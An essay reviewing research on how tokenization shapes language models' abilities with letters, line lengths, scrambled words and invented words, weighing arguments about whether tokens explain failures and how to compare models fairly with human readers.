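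To test whether Claude uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it. If *a* stands for Claude's internal numbers at the end of the example and μ꜀ for their average at count *c*, they replaced *a* with

*a* − μ₄₂ + μ꜀.

Changing *c* in this way, within the six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether Claude broke the line.

The researchers also built what they call a visual illusion. In listings of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a point from which a line's length has to be counted afresh. They inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Attention heads that normally attend to the last line break then also attended to "@@", and Claude, which had given the next line break a probability of 79%, no longer predicted it. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried affected the prediction much less. The few that disrupted it were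 mainly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". The "@@" string also misled Claude when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

People misjudge the length of a line with arrowheads at its ends, possibly because they apply a habit from three-dimensional scenes to a flat drawing. Claude seems to apply a habit from code to prose. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the two cases are directly analogous, and the strings that fool Claude would not fool a human. But Claude's error does not come from tokenization hiding letters, since a byte-level model trained on the same code could pick up the same habit.

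The researchers write in the abstract of a 2026 version of the study that language models "can perceive visual properties of text", almost the opposite of Long's title. They are right in the thin sense of "perceive". Claude may have memorised the length of each token, but it cannot have memorised how full a particular line is, so it has to work that out from its input. This ability is limited, though. A probe for the count was typically off by about five characters, and knowing that a line has about 42 characters does not reveal how many of them are r's. The findings also may not carry over to every model. Acharya and colleagues detected no separate signal for word length in 16 open models until they asked for it in the prompt, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

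Token numbers don't include character counts or counts of r's, so training probably explains why Claude is good at line breaks and poor at counting r's. Every document with fixed-width lines gives a model practice in estimating character counts, but ordinary text rarely requires it to count r's.

### Quirks at the edge of the system

Engineers tend to see tokenization as a problem of packaging. Karpathy and Turgutlu, for instance, would happily replace tokens with bytes if the cost allowed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization alongside prompt format and context length as something that can affect a model's performance on a test even if the model has the ability in question. The reasoning behind this view is roughly:

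1. The failures shrink when the text is in other tokens, or when the model first spells the word.
2. Models still understand text in very odd splits.
3. If a failure disappears when only the format changes, the format caused it.
4. So the quirks lie at the edge of the system and reveal little about its interior.

Arithmetic is the best case for this argument. GPT-3.5 made far fewer mistakes in long additions when commas forced a better grouping of the digits, with no other change to the model. Letter counting is a weaker case, since giving Llama 3.1 single characters removed only about a fifth of its errors. Spelling the word first changes more than the format, because it gives the model many more passes through its layers and works only if the model knows the spelling.

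Scrambled text is a severe test of the claim that understanding survives odd splits, because moving a few letters usually changes every token in a word. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, took passages from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and shuffled all the letters within each word. "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters", for example, became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The models had to restore the original. If *d* is the number of single-character edits that separate two texts, the share of the damage that a model repaired is

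*R* = 1 − Σ *d*(original, restored) / Σ *d*(original, scrambled).

On average, the scrambled passages were about 135 edits away from the originals.

| Model | Edits remaining | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.5 | 95.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 109.6 | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 180.8 | none; the text got worse |

GPT-4 could also answer questions about scrambled passages. It did better with an intact passage than with one whose words were replaced by random letters, and it kept 87.8% of that gain when the passage was scrambled.

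Cao and colleagues describe reading scrambled text as difficult even for humans, which is plausible, but they did not test any people. They call the popular idea that people can easily read words with shuffled middles an internet meme, but accept that people recognise common scrambled words to some extent. Someone with a pencil and plenty of time could probably restore most of the news passages, as people solve anagrams, so it would be safer to say that GPT-4 does this faster than people.

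Cao and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive, but tokenization hides the letters of a scrambled word less than those of an intact one. A tokenizer has few long tokens that match "ermtnoTuna", so it cuts the string into short pieces, which are much closer to single letters than the tokens for "Tournament" are. To restore the word, the model must match those letters with a word whose spelling it has learned. GPT-4 had therefore learned a good deal about how its tokens are spelled, even though models of its generation were notorious for miscounting r's.

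It may have learned this partly from typos. When Cao and colleagues trained a smaller Llama 2 further on text with neighbouring letters swapped, as in typing errors, the model became much better at restoring words with more thoroughly shuffled middles. The worst result in the study came from ByT5, a byte-level model. It received passages in which only a fifth of the words were scrambled, about 27 edits from the originals, and returned text that was 79 edits away. Having every letter in its input was evidently not enough, but ByT5 did so badly that it probably had not understood the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of byte-level input.

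In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested newer Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took words of at least ten letters that are normally one token, shuffled some or all of the inner letters, and compared the model's representations of the shuffled and intact words. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, the representations were almost the same by the last layer. With all of them shuffled, the similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the form of the word, whereas human readers turn to the context when the form is too damaged.

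The claim about humans in that contrast comes from other people's research, and the choice of words weakens the claim about models. The letters of a word with ten or more letters can usually spell only that word, so context is barely needed to identify it. Context matters more for "form" and "from", because shuffling the middle letters of either can produce the other. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) finds that such pairs are relatively rare in a large collection of British English and that context often makes the meaning clear. In that study, models trained only on text with the middle letters of words reordered performed nearly as well as a model trained on normal text, so they did use context to make up for missing information.

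Developers can even remove text tokens altogether. *See the Text* (2025) gives models that accept images a picture of the text instead. On three tests of language understanding, the models did about as well as they did with text tokens and needed less than a quarter as many units, so they can get meaning from text in more than one format.

The quirks are harder to attribute to the format alone. When Minixhofer and colleagues converted a subword model to bytes, most of its improvement on letter tasks came from spelling exercises rather than the switch to bytes. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compares the TokSuite models, which differ only in their tokenizers. The byte-level model does best on CUTE and its multilingual version, but not on spelling tasks as a whole, and the paper does not explain the difference.

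One participant in the discussion of Long's post compared giving single letters to an already trained model with operating on a person born blind, who does not immediately see normally afterward. The comparison fits Llama 3.1, which could repeat words split into odd pieces but could barely tell correct ones from misspelled ones. Although the tokenizer sits at the model's edge, the whole model has adapted to it. Early layers assemble tokens into words, as in Llama 2's inner lexicon, and later layers retrieve the spelling. Replacing the tokenizer does not change what these layers have learned to do.

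### When the tokenizer gets the blame for something else

A third group, in which Uzan and Pinter place Fu and colleagues and Xu and Ma, thinks that the tokenizer is often innocent. Datta and colleagues locate the fault in late layers that suppress a correct count. In general form, the argument is:

1. In many famous failures, the model has the information it needs.
2. Such a failure must arise later, in counting, in working out sounds or in choosing the output.
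3. So the tokenizer is not to blame for it.

Tokenization does not explain every mistake models make with text. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still miscounted the e's. Models also lose count of list items that are plainly separate. Even a model that received every letter could not tell from English spelling that "though" and "tough" don't rhyme.

Counting failures, which some people blame on tokens, may also be mistaken for failures of reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, report the reply from Webb and colleagues that the shuffled version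 requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do unreliably without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

The argument wrongly treats information as either present or absent. Datta and colleagues' probes recovered the count, but that signal may be too weak to override the model's tendency to answer "1". If the signal is weak because the model never learned the spelling properly, the tokenizer is still part of the cause.

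Some failures also vary with the tokenizer's vocabulary. GPT-4o was worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer. A glitch token causes errors even in a model that correctly copies unfamiliar strings when they are split into several tokens, and in most cases GlitchPatch fixed the problem by encoding the same text with other tokens. Difficulty with counting or producing output does not explain these failures.

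Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient. Receiving individual letters is not necessary for counting them, because a model can memorise how many r's each token has. It is not sufficient either, because models also miscount letters that they receive one by one. But it can make the task much easier to learn. People who blame tokens for everything and people who don't blame them at all both tend to overlook this possibility.

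### Invented words

Most of these disputes concern letter puzzles, which few people need a model to solve. Invented words are a better test because they can show whether tokens affect how a word's form suggests a meaning, which matters to readers. English speakers expect a new word beginning with "gl-" to relate to light, because of "glitter" and "glow". GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "gl" together in "glitter" (gl|itter) but splits it in "glisten" (g|listen).

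*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two Italian experiments with 60 people each. In one, participants saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Chen and colleagues asked five language models each question three times and measured how often a model's majority answer matched an individual participant's choice. They compared the models with fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by all the short letter sequences in it.

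| Agreement with individual participants | Choosing between invented words | Choosing between real words |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2% to 53.8% | 56.4% to 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% to 54.3% | 55.5% to 58.9% |
| o4-mini | 54.2% to 56.1% | 57.8% to 58.5% |
| Minerva (7 billion parameters, trained largely on Italian) | 54.8% to 58.8% | 44.3% to 50.7% |

(The ranges cover two versions of the prompt. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or slightly worse.)

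Guessing would score 50%. When the options were invented words, only Minerva beat chance, and only with one of the prompts, which may be luck given that there were ten such tests. The scores look less poor given how much people disagreed with each other. The average entropy of their answers was 0.867 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29, so even a program that always sided with the majority could not have agreed with individuals much more than 70% of the time.

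The comparison also favours fastText, because the experimenters used fastText to decide which invented words counted as related to the real ones, and picked items on which it had a clear preference. Even so, the language models seem to have had hardly any stable preference. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only 32% of the invented-word items, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin.

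Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization and gaps in the training data as explanations, but did not test either. An obvious next step would be to give the models the same words split into single letters. They also summarise work by Haslett that links tokens more directly to judgements of meaning. Models overrated the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", 骆 and 骶, which begin with the same token but have different components indicating their meaning. Models underrated the similarity of the French verb forms "entrons" and "portons", which share the ending "-ons", because the tokenizer includes the ending of "entrons" in the longer token "rons".

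These results don't fit any of the three arguments particularly well. If tokens cause the effect, their influence extends beyond the edge of the system and beyond spelling puzzles, because they change what the model takes words to mean. The results are also a poor fit for the idea that tokens are "atomic". In Haslett's examples, models treat tokens as meaningful parts of words, much as people treat prefixes and endings, though not the same parts that people use.

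### What a fair comparison would be

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that floated without support, the babies stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface. They expected the floating objects to fall, but their poor hand control had concealed this knowledge. Working around a limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, but when researchers taught one sign language, it still did not learn the grammar.

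Millière and Rathkopf redefine the distinction between competence and performance so that it doesn't assume knowledge in a human sense. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a model from showing its competence, and the letter failures include likely examples of each. A task can make extra demands, as when a question about spelling also requires counting. The model can have too little computation, which is why o4-mini read a Gomoku board much better when it reasoned for longer. Another process can also interfere, such as a tendency to answer "1".

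Whether tokenization is another obstacle of this kind depends on the competence in question. Tokens are an obstacle to counting marks in a sequence, and separating the letters is a fair way to remove it. But tokens are also part of the reason that models' knowledge of spelling is patchy, so a failure to spell a word reveals a real gap. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes, and this criterion leads to the same answer. A model spells a token correctly by retrieving the letters it has associated with that token. If it fails because that association is missing, the fault lies in the competence itself.

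They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method merely because people do it differently. Claude measures a line very differently from a reader glancing at the margin, but its method works for widths and texts it has never seen. They would not count a table of memorised answers as competence, because it could not deal with new cases. Recalling letters falls somewhere between the two. A model that has memorised the r's in each token can handle new words made of familiar tokens, but not a token it has barely learned.

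Comparisons between models and people can also go wrong by overestimating people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Assuming that human readers see every letter effortlessly is an example, since people can miss the f in "of" when counting the f's in a sentence.

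Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and each suggests a different test for letters. One is to put people under the machine's constraints. An experimenter could say "seventeen" aloud and ask people to answer immediately how many e's it has, without spelling it out or writing it down. People would still have an advantage, because most of them learned to spell at school by looking at the letters. Firestone describes a similar experiment with pictures. A vision system had labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre. But when people had to choose from the system's own list of labels, they picked the same one more often than chance would predict.

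Researchers can also let a model read as people do, with visible letters and time to go through them. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) does this to study how people read. It uses images of text instead of tokens, pointing out that a model that receives tokens skips the work of recognising shapes and letters. Tokens therefore make ordinary reading easier for a model but spelling puzzles harder, and a comparison that includes only the puzzles misses the advantage.

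Finally, researchers can adapt the task to each participant. People could recognise objects only from image patches above a sharply defined size, while vision systems seemed to have no such limit. When researchers let the systems choose their own patches, they found the same sharp limit. The letters in a token are smaller than the model's usual units, so the matching question for a person should concern something smaller than a letter. One might ask people how many letters in the printed word "strawberry" enclose a space, without letting them look at it. The answer is three (a, b and e), and most people would probably have to picture the word letter by letter to find it.
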